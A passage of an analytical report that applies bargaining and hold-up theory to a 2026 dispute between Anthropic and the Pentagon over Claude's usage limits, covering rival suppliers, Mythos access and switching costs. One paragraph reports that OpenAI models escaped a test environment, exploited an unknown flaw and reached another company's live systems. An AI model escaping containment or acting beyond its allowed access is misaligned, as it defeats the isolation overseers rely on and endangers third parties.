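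A rival's product can therefore count as part of the disagreement point if the government can use it without ending the talks. An army that runs Gemini on its chat portal while it negotiates with Anthropic over Claude already gets some of the benefit of an alternative, and under Nash's rule this improves its terms even if Gemini is the worse model. If the army could use Gemini only by signing an exclusive contract with Google, Gemini would work like an outside option instead.

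The rival offer also affects the price if the talks might collapse by accident and leave the government with only that offer. If fear of a collapse influences both sides as much as impatience does, the formula that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein derive puts half the value of the rival offer into the disagreement point. A rival offer worth 30 then counts as 15, and the price is 52.5, midway between the prices the two methods give. Amodei and Michael faced this kind of risk, since a leak, a quarrel in the press or a post by the President could have ended their talks at any time.

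The outside option principle also depends on when a side can leave the negotiation. It assumes that a side hears one more offer before leaving, as people do when they meet in person. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a variant by Shaked in which a side can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, as if by hanging up the phone. It can then present an offer as final. Whether the other side believes this depends on expectations, so several outcomes are possible.

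The example also treats the rival offer as a fixed number, whereas a real rival bargains too. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, published in 2026, analyses a seller who can trade with either of two buyers who value the good differently. The outside option principle predicts that the seller gets half the higher value or all of the lower value, whichever is larger. This prediction holds if nobody's behaviour depends on how earlier rounds went. Without that restriction, a patient seller can get anything from half the higher value to all of it, and the talks may drag on or end in a sale to the buyer who values the good less. For a government choosing between two suppliers, this means that a competitor that also bargains may be worth more to it than the table indicates.

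### How people use their alternatives in experiments

In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, a lab experiment, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had pairs of people divide a sum of money. Each person first did a dull task to earn a fallback payment, which they received if the pair failed to agree. Both knew the sum and both fallbacks. In one version of the game, each person made one demand, at the same time as the other. In the other version, they had a fixed time to exchange offers freely. Delay carried no penalty and neither person could leave early, so the standard prediction is that each gets their own fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted from the sum. Under that prediction, an extra dollar of fallback raises a person's share by 50 cents.

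Most people used their bargaining position less fully than the theory predicts. They tended to split the whole sum equally, even when one of them had a much better fallback. The exception came when one person's fallback was worth more than half the total, so that an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. In those cases, and when they could exchange offers freely, people used their advantage about as fully as the theory predicts. An earlier experiment, reported in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), found that people responded about half as much as predicted to changes in either side's fallback.

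These results look a little like the outside option principle, since modest alternatives had less effect than strong ones, but the reason is different. Under the principle, a poor alternative has no effect because nobody believes the threat to use it. In these experiments, a poor alternative had some effect, though habit or a sense of fairness reduced that effect.

Morita and Servátka (2018), in *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior*, studied how people react when the other side seeks an alternative. A seller could pay 10 to secure a fallback of 25, 35 or 65, and a buyer then made one take-it-or-leave-it offer for dividing a gain of 100. A purely selfish buyer would offer only the value of the fallback. Real buyers offered a premium above that, but it shrank as the fallback grew. It also shrank with larger fallbacks when a computer assigned them at random, so buyers were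 not simply punishing sellers for securing one. They did seem to resent a seller who had chosen to secure the fallback of 65.

Morita and Servátka accept that such feelings may be weaker when managers bargain for their companies rather than for themselves, and this probably applies to defence contracts too. But an equal split of the surplus is still hard to use as a guide there, because neither side knows its size.

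### Bargaining over a restriction

Nash illustrated his theory with two people, Bill and Jack, who can exchange their belongings but have no money. Under his rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife in return. Bill gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5. Bill gives up the ball, even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because he gains much more from the exchange than Jack does and has no other way to compensate him.

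Nash argued that if Bill and Jack could use money, they would choose the exchange with the largest total gain and use cash to even out the profits. If a unit of satisfaction is worth a dollar to each of them, Bill can keep the ball and pay Jack $5, and each gains 9 units.

A usage restriction can increase the total gain from a deal even if it makes the model less valuable to the government. Suppose the unrestricted model is worth 100 to the government, and the firm would accept as little as 20 for it. A ban on some use lowers the model's value to the government to 90 but is worth 16 to the firm, perhaps because some of its best engineers would otherwise leave. The total gain is then 90 + 16 − 20 = 86, compared with 80 without the ban, so both sides should want to keep the ban if the price can be adjusted to compensate the government. On an equal split, each side gains 43 instead of 40, and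 the price is 47 instead of 60. The firm in effect pays for the restriction by charging 13 less.

The two sides keep the ban even if the government has a strong alternative, because the ban is worth more to the firm than it costs the government. With a rival worth 55, the price falls to 35 under the outside option principle, and the firm gains 31. If the ban were worth only 4 to the firm, they would drop it regardless of which side had more bargaining power, since bargaining power affects only the price.

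If the ban is already in a contract that stays in force until both sides agree to change it, the government has to pay to remove it. Removal gains the government 10 and costs the firm 4, so if they split the difference of 6 equally, the government pays 7. This is one reason it matters whether old terms continue during a dispute. While they do, the two sides divide only the gain from changing the terms, not the whole value of the model.

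Anthropic and the Pentagon probably could not have settled this way. A company that says it cannot "in good conscience" allow something would undermine its position by naming a price for it. A Pentagon official who paid a vendor for permission to do something lawful would concede that the permission was needed. Practical obstacles include spending ceilings and the difficulty of explaining the payment to Congress.

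When the price cannot adjust, bargaining power can decide whether the ban stays in the contract. Suppose the price is fixed at 40 and the ban is worth 11 to the firm, while still costing the government 10. Each side insists on its own version of the contract, and there is no deal unless one gives in. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe John Harsanyi's model of this standoff, in which the winning version is the one with the larger product of gains. With no rival supplier, the ban stays, because the government gains 50 and the firm 20 with it, a product of 1,000, while they would gain 60 and 9 without it, a product of 540.

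If the government has a rival product worth 45 that it can use during the standoff, its gains over that alternative are only 5 with the ban and 15 without it. Multiplying the two sides' gains gives 5 × 20 = 100 with the ban and 15 × 9 = 135 without it, so the firm gives in. It drops the ban even though the ban was worth 11 to the firm and took only 10 from the government. The ban would have survived if the two could have traded it for money. It reduces the government's gain by 10 with or without the rival, but the rival leaves the government so little to lose that it can hold out.

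If the firm will not give in on any terms, the government must choose between the restricted model, which creates a surplus of 90 − 20 = 70, and the rival. If the rival is worth 55, the restricted model is still better by 15, and both sides gain at any price between 20 and 35. Under the outside option principle they settle at 35, which gives the firm 15 and the government 55, the same as it would get from the rival. The deal should fail only if the rival is worth more than 70. The unrestricted model could have beaten any rival worth less than 80, so on these numbers the restriction loses the firm the sale only if the rival is worth between 70 and 80.

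A government that leaves for a rival worth 55 may object to the restriction more strongly than assumed here. It would have to value its loss from the restriction at more than 25 instead of 10. The Pentagon might say that it did, since it feared that Claude would refuse a task in combat, and no price cut compensates a commander for that. But if the loss is about 10, the two sides together give up a gain of 15 that they could have shared through a lower price, and something else must explain why they failed to agree.

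### Why talks fail when both sides could gain

People often fail to make deals that would benefit them both. In an experiment on bargaining with outside options, Binmore, Proulx and colleagues (1998) found that hard bargaining over shares often prevented a deal.

A worthwhile deal may fail because neither side knows what it is worth to the other. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a buyer who privately knows what a good is worth and a seller who privately knows what it costs to give up. If the possible values and costs overlap, so that neither side can be sure a deal is worthwhile, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale unless an outsider subsidises it or the procedure forces someone to take part at an expected loss. The buyer has a reason to understate the good's value, and the seller has a reason to overstate its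 cost. When the true gain is small, these misstatements can prevent the sale.

Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each side secretly names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. The best any procedure can do in this case is produce a sale when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25, and this simple game does that. About 44 percent of worthwhile deals still fail, but they are the less valuable ones, so only about 16 percent of the possible gains are lost.

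The sale of the restricted model in the example would be one of the failures. With a rival worth 55 available, the government should pay no more than 35 for the restricted model, which costs the firm 20. In this game the government would bid about 32 and the firm would ask for about 38, so there would be no sale, even though both would gain at any price between 20 and 35. Without the rival, the government would be willing to pay up to 90 and the deal would go through easily. A better alternative therefore improves a government's terms when it reaches an agreement, but can make agreement less likely because there is less to gain from it.

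Garratt and Pycia reply in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the impossibility depends on assuming an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have. Fully efficient trade becomes possible if people are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices enough. This exception matters more for a family selling its house than for the Pentagon, because the price of the contract is small relative to the Pentagon's budget.

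In the dispute with Anthropic, each side was uncertain mostly about the other's attitude to the restrictions. Anthropic could not know how much the Pentagon wanted the uses that Anthropic refused to allow, or how soon other models would be ready. The Pentagon could not know whether Amodei would accept losing the contract over two clauses. His repeated offers to help the Pentagon move to another vendor were some evidence that he would, since someone who was bluffing would have had good reason not to make them.

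When information is private, a seller can do worse because it is free to sell elsewhere, as Wickelgren shows in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*. Buyers who place a low value on the good normally prove this by delaying. They cannot delay as long if the seller may leave, so the seller finds it harder to tell them from keener buyers. Some keener buyers then hold out when they would otherwise have accepted at once.

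Talks can also fail because usage terms are harder to split than a price. There is no obvious midpoint between a contract in which the supplier sets some limits and one in which only the law does. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that indivisible units cause trouble even with money. If two very patient people have to divide a dollar in whole cents, Rubinstein's model no longer predicts a single division, and any division can be an equilibrium. Nash's theory allows the two sides to draw lots for something they cannot share, but a defence ministry is unlikely to settle terms on autonomous weapons that way. In practice, the two sides can compromise through exceptions, expiry dates and trial periods. For example, a ban on autonomous targeting that lapses once the model passes an agreed test gives each side part of what it wants.

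Even when both sides know what is at stake, they may disagree about what is fair. Crawford describes experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which pairs of people divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a person a one percent chance of winning their own prize, which was typically $5 for one and $20 for the other. If they didn't agree by the deadline, both got nothing. When each person knew only their own prize, almost all pairs split the tickets equally. When both knew both prizes, the person with the smaller prize often asked for more tickets to even out the expected winnings. Across these and two related experiments, between 8 and 33 percent of pairs failed to agree. Failures were most common when both people knew enough to apply more than one idea of fairness, or when they were unsure what the other knew.

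Anthropic and the Pentagon each had a principle of this sort. Anthropic's was that a supplier may refuse some uses, and the Pentagon's was that only the law may limit the military. Either would have settled the matter if both sides had accepted it, but each made the other side's demand look unreasonable rather than just disadvantageous. Michael thought they were "very close" on the wording in March, and he may have been right, but they could still have disagreed about who was entitled to set the limits.

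The government may also care about a concession's effect on its other contracts. Hegseth had ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, and the Pentagon was buying from three other frontier developers. In the example, accepting the restriction gains the government at most 15 over the rival offer, and only if the firm cuts its price to its cost of 20. If the other three then demanded the same restriction, at a cost of 10 each, the government would lose 30. Even a 50 percent chance of this is an expected loss of 15, which would cancel the largest possible gain. A government can therefore be sensible to reject a deal that is good on its own. A supplier can reason similarly, since a limit it gives up for the Pentagon is harder to defend to its next customer.

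An experiment by Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) gives some indirect evidence that people hold out for the sake of their reputation. In theory, reasonable bargainers without alternatives have a reason to imitate stubborn ones, which causes delay, and an outside option removes that reason. The results matched this prediction only when the subjects agreed on what counted as stubborn. Subjects also took their outside options too often, so outcomes were no more efficient than when they had none. These reputations mattered only within a single negotiation, and a government worried about its other suppliers has more at stake.

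A concession's importance as a precedent depends on who finds out about it. The Pentagon could have accepted an exception in a classified annex without prompting every other developer to ask for one. But the dispute was public by mid-February, so any concession would have been public too. The publicity gave both sides more to lose by giving in, even though the contract was worth no less than before.

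## How easily can a government replace its AI supplier?

The bargaining examples used invented numbers for the rival offers, but a real government has to estimate what a rival is worth. That depends on how well the next-best model does the job, whether its maker accepts the government's terms, and how soon it will catch up with the leading model. In 2026 these factors varied so much by task that Anthropic was easy to replace in some federal offices and hard to replace in others.

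### The best model and its rivals

The leading models perform similarly on some hard tasks. In July 2026, researchers from the British and American governments published a test in which AI models attacked a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the strongest American models completed the attack six or seven times in ten. A customer who switched from one of these models to another would have noticed little difference in this kind of work.

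The leading AI models may differ more on long, open-ended work, whose quality is harder to check. If so, switching suppliers would matter little to an office that translates documents or fills in travel forms, but more to one that writes intelligence assessments from hundreds of reports.

According to Vincent, Emil Michael said that the models that military users had compared "each have different attributes depending on the mission". If he is right, the Pentagon cannot use a single ranking to measure how much it loses by giving up Claude.

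A model that does well in tests may also be unusable on a classified network. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), American intelligence agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified systems in May 2026 because those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and the classified data centres had too few of them. Anthropic's newest model ran better on those chips but could also run on the previous generation. The White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for more computing power, but Congress still had to agree, and secure data centres take a long time to build. A supplier whose model runs on older chips may therefore keep its advantage on these networks after its rivals have caught up elsewhere.

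### Customers that switched quickly

Much of the federal government stopped using Claude within days of President Trump's February 27 order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists the steps agencies took. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access the same day, and the General Services Administration suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, its shared AI service. The Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it cut Claude off before knowing what relied on it. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI, so at least some of that work had no substitute ready.

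These agencies were obeying the President and would have had to switch even if the alternatives were worse. How quickly they switched shows that they could manage without Claude, at least for a while, but it is weak evidence of how much they lost by switching.

Defence contractors also played down their dependence. Lockheed Martin said it expected "minimal impacts" because it was "not dependent on any single LLM vendor for any portion of our work" (O'Brien and Toropin 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). This is plausible, because a company can build its software so that one language model can replace another, but a contractor also has little reason to admit that it needs a product its most important customer has just banned. Microsoft, by contrast, said it would keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, after its lawyers concluded that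 it could. It evidently still wanted Claude where the rules allowed it, despite its long-standing partnership with OpenAI.

The Pentagon could also find rivals that accepted its terms. OpenAI signed within hours of the break, and eight firms had agreements for classified networks by May. Their willingness mattered as much as the quality of their models, since switching to a rival that refused the same uses would not have made those uses possible.

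However, OpenAI's deal did not cover the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services without "a follow-on modification" to the contract. This exclusion was meant to reassure people who feared surveillance, but it also left the NSA without an OpenAI contract that spring, when Anthropic released something the agency badly wanted.

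### Who got access to Mythos

On April 7, less than six weeks after Trump's order, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual cybersecurity ability. The model had found thousands of major vulnerabilities in operating systems, web browsers and other software, according to iTnews' *White House to give US agencies Anthropic Mythos access*, and it could devise ways to exploit them. Anthropic withheld it from general sale and gave selected organisations access for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access too.

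The White House responded within a week. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed Cabinet departments that his office was setting up protections that would let them use Mythos. The email gave no timetable and did not promise access, according to the Miami Herald. After it became public, an official said that no policy change was planned, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). But the administration was discussing a modified version of the model with industry and the intelligence agencies, and Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security.

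The NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was arguing in court that the company's products endangered national security, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (April 19, 2026). The agency was reportedly one of the first 40 organisations in Project Glasswing. It first used Mythos on its own systems and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. The article also cites a Financial Times report that the NSA had begun exploring offensive uses. Such uses went beyond Glasswing's defensive purpose, but Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had long permitted offensive cyber operations. Press reports quoted in the court record say that NASA also began deploying Mythos. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks before.

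Most agencies had to wait for Mythos. In June, their technology chiefs still lacked clear direction from the White House on how to get it (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*).

The NSA's tests of Mythos suggest why the agency was so interested in it. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on June 11 that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos had needed only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems". Another official reportedly said that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised exercise to test the security of internal networks. Even so, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (AP, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the model had found weaknesses in classified systems.

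The government then interrupted its own supply. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and its public version with stronger safeguards, Fable 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. A week later some NSA analysts learned that they were losing Mythos, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency's security testers reportedly lost access because they were authorised to use the model through Glasswing, but the NSA may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements.

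Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported that Anthropic won approval on June 26 to restore some access after resolving the administration's security concerns. Selected companies and agencies regained access to Mythos, and Fable returned on July 1. After the restrictions, Hegseth said that ending the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic had been "the right move", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

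Commerce aimed the order behind the two-week shutdown at foreign users, and American agencies seem to have lost access as a side effect. The shutdown therefore does not prove that the government could do without Mythos.

### Whether any usage term moved

One term did change, if officials described the NSA's contract accurately. In May, Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified agreement to let the agency keep using Anthropic's products. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the agreement left out the "any lawful use" clause and would ensure that the model was not used on Americans' data. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the NSA to keep using Mythos in the meantime, despite the Pentagon's designation.

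Three months earlier, Anthropic had lost its Pentagon contract over similar terms on surveillance. The White House wanted the agreement to serve as a model for other companies, and intelligence officials hoped it would lead to one like it with OpenAI. But officials described the contract before it was finished, so its terms may have changed, and it may never have been signed. The reported terms include nothing on autonomous weapons, the other issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

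Mythos was probably part of the reason for the concession, because the White House took little interest in a separate deal for the NSA until Anthropic had something its rivals lacked. But the same officials gave the chip shortage as the reason for Wiles's decision. Mythos could run on the chips the NSA had, but the newest ChatGPT could not, and OpenAI's contract did not cover the NSA. So even if OpenAI had released an equally good model in April, the agency could not have used it immediately on classified systems.

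The NSA also gave up little by making this concession. The law already bars it from gathering intelligence inside the United States and tightly restricts what it may collect on Americans abroad, so officials were comfortable promising not to use the model on Americans' data. They did not think the agency needed an "any lawful use" clause. In terms of the earlier example, the restriction lowered the deal's value to this buyer by perhaps 1 instead of 10, while the rival offer was worth much less than usual. Either change would have helped Anthropic, and it is unclear from this episode how much each one mattered.

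The White House, not Hegseth, made the decision, and it had less reason to worry about giving ground in a dispute that Hegseth had made his own. The Pentagon kept replacing Claude in its other work through the summer, and the appeals court's September ruling allowed it to continue, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Mythos gave Anthropic bargaining power over the work that needed Mythos, but not over the targeting and planning software where other models would do.

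### How long a lead lasts

Some experts doubted that Mythos was ever far ahead. In June more than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the administration to lift its restrictions. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly used other models for security audits. They had a reason to play down the model's power, since they were arguing that it was safe to release, but they also knew security work well.

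Any lead Mythos had in April had narrowed by July. That month OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who had reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate them, not any intention of the models to go rogue. The incident matters to a government looking for a second supplier because it showed that, about three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a rival had models that could find and use new flaws without supervision. One break-in doesn't prove that these models were as good as Mythos, and moving a model from a laboratory to a classified network would still take time, since security reviews alone can take months.

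A short lead can be worth little over a long contract. Suppose the best model would be worth $100 million to a government over two years, spread evenly, and a rival would be worth half as much for the first six months and then catch up. A government that chose the rival would lose $12.5 million, half the best model's value over those six months. If the rival never caught up, the loss would be $50 million.

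Now suppose the best model comes with a restriction that costs the government $10 million over the two years, and the rival's model has no restriction. At the same price, the government should accept the restriction if it expects the best model's lead to last more than about five months. If it expects the rival to catch up sooner, it should buy from the rival, even though the rival's model is worse today.

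If the government needs the work done in the next three months, however, the rival delivers only half the value for the whole period, and the restriction would have to be very burdensome to justify choosing the rival. Cybersecurity work is often this urgent, because a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it before an attacker with a similar model finds it. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could change the threat within months. A three-month lead could be worth far more to the NSA than to an office that writes reports, which might gain almost nothing from it.

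A new AI model can give its supplier a valuable lead, but releases are frequent and a competitor's next one can end it. In a simulated attack on a company, the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one from eighteen months before, according to British government figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. They also cite an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, whose author thought that AI developers had "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental stops one from overtaking another. A government that settles for the second-best model may still get a far more capable one than it could have bought eighteen months earlier. That may be enough for paperwork, but it is less reassuring when an adversary has the best model.

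According to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters in September that "every month this industry changes — maybe every week — who's leading", and that the Pentagon's main aim was therefore to have several models. If the lead keeps passing between companies, a government that has contracts with all of them always has the latest leading model, and no supplier stays pivotal for long.

But a company can stay ahead even if each lead is short, as long as it releases its next model before competitors match the last one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and had Mythos 5 by June. Two releases are too few to show that Anthropic will stay ahead. If it does, the Pentagon has excluded the supplier most important to Michael's strategy and will be choosing among models that are usually a few months behind.

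### Models a government can run itself

A government could also avoid depending on a supplier's goodwill by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it without the developer's help. The developer cannot then withdraw the model or monitor its use, and the user can retrain it to refuse fewer requests.

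Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced one of the strongest, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The British and American test compared it with leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine on which the model gained full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
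| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Full attacks completed, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The researchers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer might have got less out of them. Even so, Kimi K3 was a poor substitute for them on the hardest cyber work, though much better than nothing. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack from start to finish. By July, an open-weight model could sometimes do something similar, although the two simulations may have differed in difficulty.

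For the Pentagon, the main drawback of open-weight models is that the best ones are Chinese. Congress wrote the supply chain law with foreign adversaries in mind, and a department that had used it to exclude a company in San Francisco could hardly install a model from Beijing in its targeting software. Other governments may be less worried, since a model on their own computers need not send anything back to China. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict future releases, and the copy a government already has would then gradually fall behind. Large models also need a lot of hardware. Even compressed to half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters alone take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, which is awkward for agencies already short of chips.

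A government can get some of the same protection by hosting a closed model. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed copy of Claude Gov, for example. The copy does not get worse if Anthropic leaves, but an upgrade requires Anthropic to train a new model, which it can refuse to hand over. A hosted copy is therefore a good fallback in a dispute that lasts a few months, but a poor one if the dispute lasts years. The government may also still depend on another company, since American intelligence agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud.

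Most governments cannot train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models is growing two to three and a half times a year, and note that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for such work. They advise smaller countries to control where and how models run, keep open-weight models in reserve, share resources with neighbours and negotiate guarantees of access.

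Those guarantees would have to come from Washington as well as from the supplier. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning, although they had no dispute with the company. The French president said that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Europe once worried that the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis, and paid for its own satellite system, Galileo. But navigation satellites stay useful for years, while a European model that matched the world's best when it was finished would need an expensive successor within months.

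## How does sunk investment expose each side to new demands?

AI models go out of date quickly, but the work customers and suppliers do around a model can tie them together for much longer. Once an army has built its software around one firm's model, a rival's model becomes less useful to it. The firm also has less to gain by leaving if it has paid for a version only the army can use. Each side can then exploit the other's investment to demand better terms, a problem known as hold-up.

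### Where the theory comes from

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, used a printing press to illustrate the problem. The owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 for the press itself. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment to slightly more than $3,500, and the owner will accept because the alternatives are worse. The owner then loses almost $2,000 a day and would not have bought the press on those terms.

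Many firms may compete for a contract, but the winner and the customer then invest in adapting to each other, and by renewal they are close to a bilateral monopoly. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, called this change the "fundamental transformation". The adaptation may involve a factory's location, a special machine, or capacity built for one customer. It may also involve what employees learn on the job, which matters a good deal with AI.

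*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the fact that nobody can write a complete contract, which would solve the problem by settling the terms for every situation in advance. Some situations are impossible to foresee, and others would cost too much to describe. Someone must therefore have the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out, which Grossman and Hart called the residual right of control. The side that holds this right is in a stronger position when something unexpected happens, so investing is less risky for that side and more risky for the other. Grossman and Hart concluded that the right should go to the side whose investment matters more to the success of the deal.

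An "any lawful use" clause gives the government the right to decide on legal uses that nobody thought of when signing. The Pentagon has a reasonable case for the clause, since it plans operations around the model and a commander may have no time to renegotiate. The case is weaker against a limit that the supplier stated at the outset, because the buyer can plan around it. But even a stated limit leaves gaps. Michael asked Anthropic about drone swarms and hypersonic missiles, and a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" does not obviously settle those cases.

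The best-known historical example of hold-up is disputed. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that General Motors bought Fisher Body, which made its car bodies, in 1926 because Fisher had exploited a ten-year contract, partly by refusing to put its plants near GM's. Ronald Coase re-examined the records and reported in 2000 that Fisher had built plants near GM's and that there was little sign of any hold-up. The logic of the printing press example still holds, but it is less certain how often firms treat a partner they need this badly.

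### When fear of hold-up prevents investment

In the running example, the model is worth 100 to the government and costs 20 to supply, and the two sides settle on a price of 60. Suppose the firm must first spend 30 on a classified version. That spending does not affect the later talks, because the money is gone whether or not they succeed. The firm still earns 40 from the sale, which leaves it 10 ahead after the 30 it spent. But if a rival offer worth 55 to the government appears after the firm has spent the money, the price falls to 45, which also leaves the government with 55. The firm then earns only 25 from the sale and is 5 worse off than if it had never started.

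If everyone knew the rival was coming, the firm would be right not to invest, because the classified version costs 30 and improves on the rival by only 25. But if the chance of a rival is 80 percent, investing gives the two sides a combined 50 for certain, while waiting gives them an expected 44, all of it going to the government. The investment is then worth making for the two sides together, but the firm doesn't invest because it expects to lose 2.

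A large enough outlay causes the same problem even without a rival. If the classified version costs 50, the deal still produces an overall gain of 30, but an equal split of the later surplus gives the firm only 40, less than it spent. The government could promise a price of 85 in advance, which would leave each side 15 ahead. But once the firm has spent the 50, the government can find a reason to reopen the talks and offer 60, which would leave the firm 10 behind.

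The government is exposed too. Suppose it has built its systems around the first firm's model and would have to spend 20 to move. A rival offer worth 55 is now worth only 35 to the government, less than the 40 it would get by bargaining with no rival at all. Under the outside option principle, its threat to leave then has no effect on the price, which rises by 15, from 45 back to 60, even though the government never switches.

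A cautious government may therefore avoid relying too heavily on a good product. Suppose deeper integration costs nothing and makes the model worth 110 instead of 100, but creates the same switching cost of 20. The surplus rises to 90 and each side gets 45. Without the integration, the government would have used its rival offer to get 55, so integrating leaves it 10 worse off.

Sellers can overcome this reluctance with a low opening price. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, days after OpenAI made a similar offer. The publicity may have justified the low price, but the offers also make sense if the companies expected agencies to find the models hard to give up.

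### The supplier's hold on the government

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) that software built around one model's peculiarities may be costly to "transplant" to another. By early 2026 the Pentagon was using software of this kind, Palantir's Maven Smart System. Reuters reported in *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) that the system relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude, and that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the system. Palantir's Maven-related contracts were potentially worth more than $1 billion.

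Scientific American points out that every model fails in its own way, so users who had learned when to distrust Claude had to learn this again for its replacement. The replacement also needed security approval, and one expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months."

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from every system and network, and applied the ban to defence contractors' Pentagon work too. Michael said in June that the removal was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. It finished at the start of October. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays a BBC report that it ran late because Claude was in so many systems. The removal therefore took about seven months, even though the Pentagon was in a hurry and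 had other suppliers willing to replace Anthropic.

The financial cost is unknown, and other companies bore part of it. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, described terminated contracts and technology firms that had to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Some of this work may have been unnecessary. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), government lawyers had told the district court that the designation at issue there did not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a military system. A month later, the trade associations said their members still could not tell what the rules required.

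If contractors pay for the rebuilding, leaving a supplier costs the Pentagon less than the full price of the work, which makes its threat to leave more credible. The Pentagon can probably shift the cost this way more easily once than repeatedly, because contractors can raise their prices to cover the risk of another forced switch.

Anthropic did not use this dependence as the theory predicts. It did not ask for more money or new restrictions, and it offered to help the Pentagon leave. It defended limits the Pentagon had accepted before Claude was embedded in its systems. Once Claude was embedded, those limits became harder for the Pentagon to reject.

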